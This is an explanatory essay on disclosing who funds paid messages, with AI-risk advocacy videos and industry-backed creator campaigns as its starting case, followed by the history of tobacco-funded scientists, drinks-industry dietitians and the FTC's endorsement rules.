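# Disclosure of funding in AI risk communication, and the precedents from science, public health and politics

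## What disclosure of funding means

Disclosure of funding means telling an audience who paid for a message. Examples include a drug company's name at the foot of a medical paper and the tag "#ad" under an Instagram photo. The practice exists because payment can change what people say, or whether they address a subject at all, and audiences usually cannot tell from the message alone.

The question now also arises in the public argument about artificial intelligence (AI), where two camps pay creators. Creators, also called influencers, are people who publish to their own following on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or similar platforms. One camp is AI safety groups, nonprofits that campaign or do research to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. The other is political groups that have backers in the AI industry and want fewer restrictions on it.

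On 1 April 2026 Melissa Strahle, a lifestyle creator with 1.4 million Instagram followers, posted a video in favour of investing in American technology. The post was labelled as an ad but did not name the advertiser, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet that followed up a report in WIRED. Some months earlier SciShow, a science channel co-founded by the YouTube educator Hank Green, had released an episode about losing control of AI. The AI safety group ControlAI sponsored the episode, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

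### Four facts a disclosure can reveal

A disclosure can tell an audience that someone paid for a message, who paid, where the money originally came from, and who controlled the wording. People tend to treat these as the same thing, but a message can reveal one and hide the rest.

Strahle's post originally disclosed that it was an ad but not who paid for it, so viewers had to guess whether the payer was a phone maker, a trade body or a campaign. The Insider later found that a line had been added to the caption about a partnership with Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. (A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money but must name its donors.) The new line named the payer, but anyone who had already scrolled past would have missed it.

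The payer behind the SciShow episode was fairly easy to identify. ControlAI (2025) announced the video on its own feed on 31 October, and five weeks later a hostile essay, fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), named the group as the video's financier. But ControlAI's announcement used the word "partnered", which can mean anything from lending footage to paying a full fee.

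A viewer who reads "Build American AI" in a caption learns who paid but not where the money came from. Leading the Future says leaders at OpenAI, Palantir, Perplexity and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz support it. OpenAI and Palantir told WIRED that they had not funded it or Build American AI. Both statements can be true, since executives can give their own money. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation in an AI watchdog's publication, connects Build American AI to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It also calls Build American AI a dark-money group, critics' term for nonprofits that campaign on issues without publishing their donors.

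The same gap exists on the other side. The fromjason.xyz essay called ControlAI's own funding opaque and agreed with a commentator who said the group felt like a propaganda arm of the AI industry. That is an odd charge against an organisation that campaigns for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and the essay had no funding record to support it. When donors are unknown, people tend to guess in line with their suspicions. Some organisations disclose more. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a page from a nonprofit that researches AI trends, lists donations of $70,000 or more with their dates and often their purposes, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Readers still have to look up Coefficient Giving to learn that it is the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

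Editorial control, the power to set, approve or veto what the speaker says, is what audiences learn about least often. In a later stage of the campaign that included Strahle's post, marketing agencies offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video and suggested wording. In one sample, the speaker says they have just learned how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and that they worry about their children's data. An ad notice on such a video would be accurate, but viewers would still think the discovery and the worry were the creator's own. By contrast, when the animation channel Rational Animations partnered with ControlAI, its notes credited the script to one of its own writers and Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and mentioned extensive feedback and rounds of revision from ControlAI.

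A funder does not always control the work it pays for. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the collected rules of US federal agencies, gives the example of a drug company that pays for a study but leaves its design and conduct to an outside research organisation. The company should still disclose the payment when it advertises the findings, because readers might weigh them differently if they knew. Naming a sponsor in a video's credits doesn't show whether the sponsor wrote the script or first saw the video on the day it came out.

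### Terms

Everyday speech uses "sponsor" or "backer" for almost anyone with money behind a message. The terms below are narrower.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Whoever supplies the money behind a message, directly or through others | A foundation that pays for a documentary, and equally the family that gives to the foundation |
| Sponsor | The organisation that pays the speaker directly and that the audience should hear about | ControlAI, for the SciShow episode |
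| Ultimate donor | The person or company whose money reaches the speaker through a sponsor | An executive who gives to a nonprofit, which then hires creators |
| Paid messenger | Anyone who receives money or benefits and speaks on the matter the payer cares about | A dietitian who takes a drinks company's fee and posts about sugar |
| Front group | An organisation with an independent-sounding name that serves a funder it does not make plain | A "Citizens' Alliance for Fair Bills" that runs on one power company's money |
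| Astroturfing | Presenting an organised, paid campaign as the spontaneous action of ordinary people | Actors who pose as local residents at a public hearing |
| Issue advocacy | Persuasion about a policy or a danger, as opposed to a product or a candidate | A video that asks viewers to support limits on AI |
| Label | A notice of payment attached to the message itself | "Ad for Acme" in the first line of a caption |
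| Register | A public database of payments, separate from the messages | A website where patients look up what drug companies paid their doctor |

A label reaches viewers as they watch, but it has room for very little and works only if they notice it. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices advertising, wants a disclosure to be "difficult to miss". Under its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), a notice on the creator's profile page does not count, and neither does one that appears only after a click on "more". A register can hold amounts, dates and purposes, but it informs only people who look it up. For example, Carnegie Corporation's *Complexly* (2026), a register entry, records a 24-month grant from the foundation to the company behind SciShow for videos on nuclear risk, but someone who comes across one of those videos in a feed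 will not have read it.

### Why an audience might want to know

The obvious use of funding disclosure is to judge bias. In answers to advertisers and influencers, FTC staff discuss a YouTuber who reviews knives that manufacturers send for free and is sure that the gifts make no difference. The staff still advise disclosure, because the gifts might affect how viewers regard the reviews. A reviewer who lists a product's faults along with its merits should disclose a payment too.

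Who paid for a video matters more when viewers have to rely on the speaker's judgement than when they can check the argument themselves, because payment doesn't change an argument's merits. Few viewers can check a claim about what AI systems will be able to do in five years, so they rely on the speaker to judge whether the subject deserves their worry, and payment can influence that judgement. Payment can also determine which videos get made, since a creator may believe everything in a sponsored video that they would not have made without the fee.

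The information also lets people notice that several voices have one source. Suppose a viewer thinks that an independent speaker is twice as likely to back a good policy as a bad one. If five such speakers each decide independently to back a policy, the viewer's odds that it is good should be multiplied by 2 to the fifth power, or 32. Now suppose that one funder recruited all five, and would have found five willing speakers whether the policy was good or bad. Their agreement should then leave the viewer's odds unchanged. The five videos look identical in both cases, so the viewer can tell the cases apart only if a disclosure names the common funder.

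Model Republic reported in November 2026 that a single marketing firm, Urban Legend, had likely paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry, and that most of the posts gave no hint of it. The evidence is indirect because it rests on tracking links the posts shared, and the firm declined to comment. Straight Arrow News' *Comedian’s alleged 'fishy' $25k job offer illuminates sponsored information industry* describes a similar, smaller case. The comedian Ryan Kelly says a public relations company offered him $25,000 to declare a Cambodian businessman innocent of money laundering, and sent him a page telling him what to say. He refused. Two other creators had posted videos that closely matched the script he described, and both sets of videos disappeared after he went public. Nobody has shown that those two creators took money, but a viewer who saw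 videos from both would have taken them for two independent opinions.

### Why a speaker might keep quiet

Speakers fear that disclosing their funding will get them dismissed. Political groups with tech-industry backers call people who warn about AI catastrophe "doomers", and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about the technology. A creator who names an AI safety group as sponsor gives critics an easy reason to ignore the video. Creators on the other side have the same worry about the phrase "dark money". This is a weak reason not to disclose, because if viewers would think differently once they knew about the payment, then it matters to them, which is the FTC's ground for disclosure. A stronger concern is that audiences will over-correct and reject true claims because of who paid to spread them. Experiments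 could test whether they do.

Donors may want to stay anonymous because they fear for their safety or privacy. Some people feel strongly enough about AI that this fear is more than an excuse. In 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But Altman was already famous, so the attack is weak evidence of what would happen to an obscure donor whose name appeared on a list. These concerns also justify anonymity much more for private individuals than for companies, which mostly risk losing customers.

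Contracts can also forbid disclosure. The Russian trade outlet Sostav, relaying a Guardian report, describes advertisers who make some creators sign confidentiality agreements that bar them from revealing the use of AI in adverts. Those agreements cover how an advert was made, not who paid for it, but a sponsor could draft one that covered its own name or its part in the script.

Some speakers need no particular reason to leave their funding undisclosed. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting before the 2026 US midterm elections in which 35% of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment.

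### Four families of rules, and the gap between them

Advertising law requires sellers, and the people they pay to recommend things, to disclose any material connection between them, meaning one that could change how much weight the audience gives the recommendation. Journal and professional codes ask scientists, doctors and journalists to declare their interests, and editors or professional bodies enforce these codes. Lobbying law requires people who are paid to influence officials, or who speak for foreign interests, to list their clients on a public register. Election law requires those who spend money to elect or defeat candidates to identify themselves in their adverts and, in many cases, to report their donors.

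Each family of disclosure rules was developed for a particular situation, and a paid message about a danger may not fit any of them. For example, an American charity might pay a popular science creator to make a ten-minute video on AI risk that ends by asking viewers to join a campaign.

The FTC's guides define an endorsement as a promotional message "for a product", with "product" including a service, brand, company or industry. The charity's video promotes none of these. FTC staff add that a message is not an endorsement if it isn't advertising by or for a marketer, and that the agency has no jurisdiction over political advertisements. The agency does treat paid attacks on a competitor as potentially deceptive, but the charity has no competing product to sell. Because the definition includes industries, a paid post praising American AI companies looks closer to an endorsement than a paid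 warning about them does. It is doubtful that a regulator would act on that reading, since the praise might itself count as political.

Anyone can become a YouTuber without joining a professional body that enforces a code of conduct. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) asks what standards apply to fact-based creators such as Green. SciShow alone has almost 8.5 million subscribers, and few newspapers have an audience that large.

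Lobbying law mostly covers contact with officials, whereas the video addresses the public. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act does cover public persuasion, which is why Kelly raised it in connection with the offer he refused, but it requires a foreign client, and the charity in the example is American. Election law has little bearing on a video that mentions no candidate or vote.

Carnegie's nuclear series will be in the same position as AI risk communication. It will have a funder, discuss a danger and express a view of current policy, without selling a product or involving a candidate for office.

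Platforms' own rules fill part of the gap. YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* counts a video as sponsored if a company financed any part of it, and says that sponsorships generally promote the third party's "brand, message, or product". The word "message" covers issue advocacy, though "company" is an awkward description of a charity. YouTube's standard notice tells viewers only that a video includes paid promotion. The creator chooses whether to add the sponsor's name or anything about donors or scripts.

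## The scientists paid by tobacco companies

Researchers know more about the tobacco industry's hidden payments to scientists than about almost any other industry's, because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Many of those documents concern second-hand smoke. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a Japanese study linking it to lung cancer, and in 1986 the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that it caused disease.

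The added risk to any one person was small. A large European study later estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer. Small effects are hard to measure, which left room for argument. But the finding threatened sales because it meant smoking was no longer only a private risk, and governments could ban it in offices and bars. As early as 1978 a polling firm, the Roper Organization, had advised the Tobacco Institute, the industry's US trade association, to develop and publicise medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

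### How the companies recruited scientists

Philip Morris called its project to recruit scientists Whitecoat. In February 1988 its staff told British tobacco companies that the company wanted a team of scientists in each important country, organised by one coordinating scientist and American lawyers. The teams would review the literature or do new work on second-hand smoke "to keep the controversy alive", according to meeting notes quoted in Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency.

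A participant from British American Tobacco wrote down how the recruitment worked. The coordinators or lawyers first asked scientists whether they were interested in indoor air quality, without mentioning tobacco. They collected CVs and dropped anyone who was obviously against smoking. They sent the remaining scientists reading material and asked for their genuine opinion as independent consultants. If any wanted to go further, someone from Philip Morris contacted them. Company scientists then set the general direction of the research, while lawyers filtered out sensitive areas. The note-taker thought it questionable for outside lawyers to be so deeply involved in basic science.

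In a 1987 telex, Philip Morris complained that a Belgian doctor had received the same questions and a contract offer from two people working for the industry, and that the attention had made him uneasy.

A scientist could go through this whole process without lying or changing their mind, because the lawyers picked people who already doubted the evidence and gave them money, conferences and journalists to talk to. Their agreement, like that of the five speakers recruited by one funder, is very weak evidence about whether the smoke was harmful.

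By 1988 the Tobacco Institute had built a team of 14 academics, eight of them hired in the previous three months, and 23 professional consultants. It expected them to testify before Congress, write to journals, speak at conferences and tour the media. Its staff noted that the consultants' willingness to work for tobacco limited their credibility, and that academics had the same problem to a lesser degree. The industry therefore expected audiences to discount a speaker once they knew who was paying, which is a good reason to think it kept the payments quiet on purpose.

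In *Science for hire*, Muggli, Hurt and Blanke (2003) used the companies' files to show that the industry and its lawyers had designed the international consultants programme as a "product" to protect companies from smoking restrictions abroad, and that the lawyers played a central part in managing it. In Southeast Asia the consultants' fees came through Covington and Burling, a Washington law firm, according to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*. The companies also encouraged consultants there to seek research assignments from government bodies, to make the group more credible.

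In Britain, The Guardian's *Tobacco Firm Paid Scientists as Stooges* (1998) described a 1990 memo in which the same law firm claimed that one of its consultants was an editor of The Lancet, a leading medical journal, and that another advised a parliamentary committee. The lawyers were reporting to their client, so they had a reason to make their recruits sound important. SourceWatch's *Tobacco's Secondhand Science of Smoke-Filled Rooms* quotes industry lawyers' plans for a conference in Lisbon on air quality in warm climates, which more than 100 scientists were due to attend. The stated aim was to make second-hand smoke look insignificant next to other air problems, with "some degree of 'balance'" to make the conference persuasive.

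Participants disagree about how much the industry pressured scientists. Farsetta reports in *Who's Blowing Smoke Where?* that the pharmacologist Sorell Schwartz testified that the Tobacco Institute's publicity staff found his group uncooperative and urged it to "take a more advocative position". John Rupp, a former Institute lawyer, insisted that the industry had paid for an objective appraisal. Both could be right about different scientists, because a company that chooses its experts carefully needs to pressure only a few of them.

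### The Center for Indoor Air Research

Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard set up the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) in 1988 to give grants. Its name did not mention tobacco. Its Science Advisory Board reviewed applications much as a public funder would, and the center awarded about $11.2 million through this review between 1989 and 1993. Tobacco executives on its board of directors awarded another $4.0 million themselves, as "special-reviewed" projects.

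Seventy per cent of the projects that went through the scientific board studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned second-hand smoke. Bero interprets the ordinary grants as a way to gain credibility and draw attention to other pollutants, and the special ones as a source of data for hearings and lawsuits. Six CIAR-funded investigators testified at government hearings, and every statement they submitted supported the industry. A congressional subcommittee found that somebody had altered and fabricated the data in one CIAR-funded study, which had concluded that good ventilation could keep air clean with moderate smoking.

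In 1993 Rupp, by then at Covington and Burling, wrote that CIAR did not try to influence the substance of its grantees' work. In the same letter he said the center's value depended on the industry helping to choose useful projects and getting the findings to decision makers. A grantee could therefore truthfully report that the funder had never changed the manuscript, even though the funder influenced which projects received money and which findings were publicized.

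Readers who saw CIAR in an acknowledgement learned the sponsor's name but not that cigarette companies funded it. Philip Morris used a similar arrangement in Europe, where industry money went through Covington and Burling to a scientists' group called the Association for Research on Indoor Air. The group's coordinator wrote that this allowed members to remain independent of the industry, though everyone involved knew it was tobacco money.

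### Thirteen scientists and $156,000

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its finding that second-hand smoke causes cancer around the start of 1993. The tobacco industry paid 13 scientists more than $156,000 in total for letters and some manuscripts attacking the report and related studies. Associated Press' *Tobacco industry paid thousands to scientists to criticize EPA report* relays reporting by the Saint Paul Pioneer Press, which found the payments in court documents. Lawyers edited some letters before they were sent, and there is some evidence that law firms wrote letters for the scientists to sign.

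The Tobacco Institute paid Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician at American University, $10,000 for one letter in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). A small note at the bottom of the letter disclosed that the Tobacco Institute had supported the analyses and that the views were Mantel's own. Mantel told reporters that he would never actively do anything for the industry and only wrote when something unsuitable appeared in print, which may well be true. Some of the other letter writers had also disclosed industry ties, but editors said they hadn't known that the writers received thousands of dollars for the letters. Readers can't tell from a note that the Tobacco Institute "supported" an analysis whether the scientist received some computer time or a month's salary for a page of text.

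The payments became public because Minnesota and a health insurer sued the cigarette makers. The companies settled in May 1998 for $6.6 billion, and newspapers were reporting the letters by August (Standard-Times, *Big Tobacco Paid Scientists to Criticize Smoke Report*, 1998). Readers of the letters had waited about five years to learn of the payments. Later that year a settlement with 46 states released millions more documents and closed CIAR. In 2000, however, Philip Morris started a research programme with a similar structure, and three of its six advisory board members had previous ties to CIAR.

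The federal government then sued under racketeering law. According to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, it filed its complaint in September 1999, the trial began in 2004, and Judge Gladys Kessler issued a ruling in August 2006, which an appeals court upheld in part in 2009. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation quotes her finding that the companies made "joint efforts to undermine and discredit the scientific consensus" on second-hand smoke. Courts with the power to demand documents uncovered this, not journals' disclosure policies.

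### Did the money predict the conclusions?

Review articles summarise a field for doctors and officials who can't read every study. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995, drawn from two medical databases and a collection of symposium papers. It tested whether a review's conclusion was associated with its quality, its authors' affiliations, its peer-review status, its topic or its year of publication.

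Only affiliation with the tobacco industry predicted whether a review would conclude that passive smoking was harmless (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that affiliated authors were "88 times more likely" to conclude this, which misreads the odds ratio. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. Suppose one in eight independent reviews found no harm, which is odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 88 gives about 12.6 to 1, or a chance of 93%. Industry-linked authors would still be about seven times as likely to find no harm, and even the bottom of the confidence interval would put their chance at about 70%.

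A review's funding source was the best predictor of its conclusion, but three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

Barnes and Bero's result does not show that the money changed anyone's mind, since the lawyers' selection of people who already agreed would produce the same pattern. Either way, if industry-linked reviewers almost always find no harm, another review by one of them that finds no harm is weak evidence that there is none.

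### Disclosure forms and refusals

Medical journals now rely mainly on authors to declare their funding and other financial ties. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a small group of editors whose recommendations many other journals follow, publishes a standard form. Authors list all support for the manuscript itself, with no time limit. They also list ties from the past 36 months with any company or nonprofit whose interests the manuscript could affect, including grants, consulting fees, lecture fees, paid expert testimony and stock. Nobody routinely checks the answers, but journals can correct or retract an article if an omission comes out later.

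This would have caught some of what the tobacco companies did. A consultant with a current contract would have had to report it, even if the contract had not paid for the article. But the form has no field for sums, so JAMA's editors still would not have learned about Mantel's $10,000 from it. And an author who received money through a law firm or CIAR could name only the law firm or CIAR, leaving the editor to work out whose money it was.

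Some journals decided that disclosure was not enough. In July 1995 JAMA published five papers criticising tobacco industry support for research, and an editorial urging medical schools and researchers to refuse the industry's money. That December two journals of the American Lung Association announced they would stop accepting papers funded by tobacco companies, according to Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a news report from about 1996. The concern in the JAMA editorial was that the funding gave the companies an "appearance of credibility". A company gets some of that credibility from a respected journal's name even if a footnote discloses the payment.

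A journal that refuses a funder's papers will turn away correct findings along with bad ones, and it still depends on authors to disclose their funding. The funder can also turn to other journals. Truth Initiative's *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science* describes the industry sponsoring entire issues of prestigious journals in recent years.

### The objection that funding says nothing about truth

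In a 1993 JAMA essay, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called conflict-of-interest rules a "new McCarthyism" in science. He mainly argued that a study is right or wrong because of its data and reasoning, and that pointing to its funding is a way to dismiss it without reading it.

Bero, a critic of the tobacco industry, writes that some of the industry's criticisms of the EPA's draft report were valid, and that the agency improved the report in response. Rejecting every comment funded by tobacco companies would have left those errors in.

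A related complaint is that disclosure rules are applied to one side only. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, James Enstrom, whose work on passive smoking had drawn criticism over tobacco funding, argues that his critics simply disliked his results. He says that Jonathan Samet, a prominent critic, had not reported his own interests, and points to Samet's testimony in the Minnesota tobacco trial. Whatever the merits of that charge, it seems right that someone who testifies against an industry should say so when writing about it. Bero's own chapter opens by listing grants from the American Cancer Society and a University of California tobacco research programme.

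The trouble with telling readers to judge the work itself is that the work often doesn't show what went wrong. In Barnes and Bero's sample a review's quality score did not predict its conclusion, so a reader who checked the methods would not have spotted the pattern. (Their estimate for quality was very imprecise, so it could have mattered somewhat.)

The Japanese Spousal Smoking Study is a clearer example. The industry wanted to show that Hirayama had counted some secret smokers as non-smokers, which would have made second-hand smoke look more dangerous than it was. The law firm Covington and Burling managed the project, and a tobacco company scientist supervised it. When the paper came out in 1995, its only named author was an industry consultant, and it acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". Ten years later E. Yano, one of the original Japanese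 investigators, who had kept the data, reported that the published analysis left out data that didn't support the industry's argument, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Careful reading of the paper in 1995 would not have revealed this. The funding note gave readers a reason to be suspicious, but it didn't mention the law firm.

So funding is poor grounds for calling a paper false, but it is a good reason to ask for the data and look for confirmation from someone else. Experiments have tested how far ordinary readers discount a paper when they see a funding note.

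### Speech that journal rules don't reach

Much of the tobacco campaign took place outside journals, where readers had no disclosure form to consult. In 1993 John Luik published an attack on the EPA's finding in Bostonia, a magazine without peer review. The article looked independent, but Luik had corresponded regularly with the chairman of a European cigarette manufacturers' association about its content and where to publish it. The Tyee (2004) named the former cancer researcher Gio Gori as one of dozens of experts whom the industry paid and presented to the media as independent. In 1999 Gori appeared in British Columbia as co-author of a book attacking the EPA's decision.

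Newspapers and magazines probably did more than journals to make the science look unsettled. Of 272 press articles about passive smoking research between 1981 and 1994, 168 concluded that the research was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies they cited came from the industry, but industry representatives were interviewed in about half of the newspaper articles. Better disclosure in journals would have had little effect on those interviews.

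Disclosures also get lost when people cite a paper. Industry sponsors paid for six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993, and two of the six did not clearly acknowledge the funding. Industry advocates later cited symposium papers and letters to editors as though they were balanced, peer-reviewed science. Someone who saw such a paper cited in a government submission would not have seen its funding note, if it had one.

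The same gap exists today. The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, funded by Philip Morris International, also gave money to groups that spoke outside journals. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes a grantee who argued against a ban on smoking in cars before a New Zealand parliamentary committee, saying science had not proved that smoke in cars causes disease. Parliaments can set their own rules for witnesses. A scientist who makes the same argument in a social media video has no editor to require disclosure, so whether viewers learn about the money depends on advertising law, the platform or the scientist's conscience.

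## The dietitians paid by drinks companies

Drinks companies have paid university scientists, much as the tobacco companies did. More recently they have paid dietitians who post on social media, where no journal editor asks about funding. The FTC responded to the dietitians' posts with letters that describe in unusual detail what a paid creator in the United States must tell viewers.

### Coca-Cola and the Global Energy Balance Network

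The Global Energy Balance Network was a nonprofit that began in 2014 under James Hill, who directed a nutrition centre at the University of Colorado. It told Americans worried about their weight to think more about exercise and less about diet. Chew (2015), reporting in Fortune, quoted a video in which the network's vice president, Steven Blair, complained that the media kept blaming overeating, fast food and sugary drinks, and said there was "really virtually no compelling evidence" that this was the cause.

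In August 2015 The New York Times reported that Coca-Cola was funding the network. The company had given $1.5 million to help start it, according to Fortune (2015). *Coca-Cola responds to criticism over research funding* (Groden, 2015) reported that the chief executive, Muhtar Kent, answered critics in an op-ed, calling himself "disappointed".

The network defended itself by saying that the money was an "unrestricted gift" and that Coca-Cola had "no input" into its activities. In late November the Associated Press (AP) reported on emails that contradicted the claim of "no input". Coca-Cola had helped choose the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested material for its website, according to The New York Times' *Group Funded by Coke to Fight Obesity Disbanding*. The gift may still have been "unrestricted", but the claim of "no input" was false. So for three months the public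 knew who had paid, and roughly how much, but had a false account of who controlled the message.

The University of Colorado announced on 6 November that it was returning $1 million because the donation was creating a distraction. The University of South Carolina kept $500,000 and said there had been no misuse of funds. KSL, which carried the AP's story, also reported the retirement of Rhona Applebaum, the Coca-Cola executive who had first managed the relationship. On 30 November the network announced on its website that it was "discontinuing operations due to resource limitations" (Kmietowicz, 2015, *Coca-Cola funded group set up to promote "energy balance" is disbanded*). Read alone, that message made the closure look like an ordinary budget problem.

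### The aspartame posts

Aspartame is the artificial sweetener in Diet Coke and many other diet drinks. In July 2023 the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) classified it as possibly carcinogenic. Baking Business reported that a separate expert committee left the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.8 grams a day for a 70-kilogram adult. The US Food and Drug Administration considered aspartame safe.

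In the summer of 2023, the hashtag #safetyofaspartame spread through health professionals' accounts. Steph Grasso, a dietitian with 2.2 million TikTok followers, called the WHO's warnings "clickbait". Cara Harbstreet, a dietitian in Kansas City, told her followers not to worry about "fear mongering headlines". *The food industry pays 'influencer' dietitians to shape your eating habits* (2023), an investigation by The Examination and The Washington Post, linked at least 35 posts by ten dietitians, a doctor and a fitness influencer to the American Beverage Association, the trade and lobbying group for Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and other companies. The association acknowledged organising the campaign, but the fees remain unknown. Several dietitians told the reporters that companies generally pay a few thousand dollars per video.

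By the association's own count, 11 of the 35 videos named it when they first appeared. Its spokesman argued that the campaign's disclosures were adequate because the posts carried a paid-partnership flag, the hashtag or the address of a website, safetyofaspartame.com. The association's logo was at the bottom of the site's page, so a viewer relying on the address would have had to open the site and scroll down to learn who was paying.

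Mary Ellen Phipps, who specialises in diabetes care, marked her video "Paid partnership" and #ad, but a viewer had to ask in the comments who the partner was. Phipps named the association and added that it was insulting to suggest she would compromise her ethics for money. Another viewer replied that they were disillusioned.

The practice went well beyond aspartame. The reporters archived more than 6,000 posts by 68 dietitians who each had at least 10,000 followers on Instagram or TikTok. About half had promoted food, drinks or supplements within the previous year, and 17 of the 33 who posted paid content had failed at least once to disclose it clearly. The Canadian Sugar Institute, another trade group, had paid at least a dozen dietitians. One advised parents to let children eat as much candy as they wanted after trick-or-treating.

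The aspartame posts may well have been right about cancer, and the American Beverage Association stressed that nobody had questioned what they said. But viewers saw what looked like a dozen independent professionals, although one lobby had recruited them all.

### What the FTC requires

On 13 November 2023, FTC staff sent warning letters to the American Beverage Association and ten of the people it had paid, and to the Canadian Sugar Institute and two of its dietitians. The Examination's *US regulator cracks down on food industry for paid dietitian 'influencer' posts* (2023) described the letters as the agency's first enforcement action against major food and drink trade groups over social media marketing.

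The letters apply the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which interpret the federal ban on deceptive advertising. A material connection can be a fee, a free product, a family tie or the chance to appear on television. The speaker has to disclose it if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it. A doctor who praises a product in a television advert need not disclose an ordinary fee, because viewers expect advertisers to pay the people in their adverts, but does have to disclose a share of the sales. If the company pays the same doctor to post on social media, the FTC wants the fee disclosed too, because viewers there may take the post for an independent professional opinion. A dietitian working for the soft drinks industry would also have to disclose it, because few people expect that connection.

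Creators don't have to disclose how much they received. FTC staff advise them that the word "paid" is enough, whether they got $100 or $1,000. A fully compliant post can therefore leave viewers as uninformed about the amount as JAMA's readers were about Nathan Mantel's $10,000.

The FTC (2023) letter to Grasso shows what "clear and conspicuous" means in practice. Her videos endorsed aspartame in both speech and pictures, so they needed disclosures in both, but they contained none. Her captions included "#ad", but in the sixth or seventh line, and Instagram and TikTok show only the first two or three lines until someone clicks. She also used the platforms' "Paid partnership" tag, which FTC staff thought viewers could too easily miss. The FTC encourages creators to use such tags in addition to their own disclosures. If a tag is inadequate, the agency holds the creator and the brand responsible,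 not the platform.

The staff's last complaint was that Grasso had not identified the sponsor. Even someone who noticed the tags might not have realised that the sponsor wanted to sell products containing aspartame, and so could not judge how much weight to give her. The FTC does not always require the sponsor's name. Starting a post with "#ad" is likely to be enough if the post praises one brand of pasta, because the reader can see who benefits. Staff recommend naming the sponsor when its identity is unclear and would matter to the audience. Paid messages about a policy or a danger would usually meet both conditions, if the rules covered them.

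Viewers also have to understand the name. The FTC objected to "AmeriBev" and "cdnsugarnutr" because those abbreviations did not make clear that industry groups had sponsored the posts.

Advertisers, the creators they pay, and the agencies and public relations firms that hire and direct those creators can all be liable when a creator fails to disclose. Advertisers should tell paid creators to disclose, monitor whether they do, and act when they don't. In practice the FTC usually pursues advertisers and their agencies, and individuals mainly when they have ignored warnings.

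The guides do not have the force of law, and the dietitians faced no fine for the posts they had already made. The FTC gave them 15 days to explain what they would change. But each letter came with a "notice of penalty offenses", a list of practices that the Commission has found unlawful in earlier cases. Someone who does one of these things after receiving the notice can face a civil penalty, which in 2023 was up to $50,120 per violation.

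By 5 December all 12 influencers had deleted the flagged posts, according to The Examination. The American Beverage Association had first asked them to edit the videos, then decided that removing them was more efficient. Deleting the videos did not inform people who had already watched them. At least six of the 12 disclosed their sponsors more clearly in later adverts, and some viewers reacted badly. "Unfollowing you because you're a sellout," one wrote. Others changed little. Idrees Mughal, the doctor in the group, was soon defending sweeteners again, this time for the British Soft Drinks Association, which he named in the text beside the video but not in the video itself. Before the letters went out, David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, had told reporters that nobody in the business thought the agency had the resources to police this market.

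### The honest-opinion rule

The guides also require an endorsement to reflect the speaker's honest opinion, belief or experience. Sponsors may supply the text, as long as it is true of the person who posts it. Experts must also use their expertise. A dermatologist who calls an acne treatment "clinically proven" is liable if the study behind the claim had flaws that a dermatologist should have spotted.

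Disclosing a payment is not enough when the sponsor pays only for favorable opinions. If a manufacturer offers customers $20 for each positive review, the reviews are deceptive even if every one mentions the $20. A clear disclosure is enough if customers know they will also be paid for a negative review.

The dietitians seem to have met this standard. Lindsay Pleskot, whom the Canadian Sugar Institute paid, said that her sponsored posts had the same message she had "shared organically for years". Jenn Messina, another of its dietitians, said she pitched the ideas herself and had "full say" over the result. Nothing in the published record contradicts them. But the rule protects viewers only from speakers who lie about their views, not from a sponsor who recruits as the tobacco lawyers did, by finding the dozen most sympathetic people in a profession of 78,000 and paying only them.

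### The soda posts of 2025

In March 2025 several conservative accounts on X posted near-identical objections to proposals to stop people buying soda with food stamps, the federal food aid now called SNAP. Many mentioned President Trump's love of Diet Coke. On 22 March the conservative journalist Nick Sortor put the posts side by side and said that a firm called Influenceable had supplied the talking points and paid for the posts. According to his account in The Daily Beast, none of the posters had disclosed a payment. Fang (2025) reports in *Sugary Soda Industry's Covert Influencer Campaign Falls Apart* that Sortor also published text messages soliciting posts, and that the firm's offers went up to $1,000 each. Eric Daugherty, one of the posters, confirmed the allegations and called what he had done "dumb".

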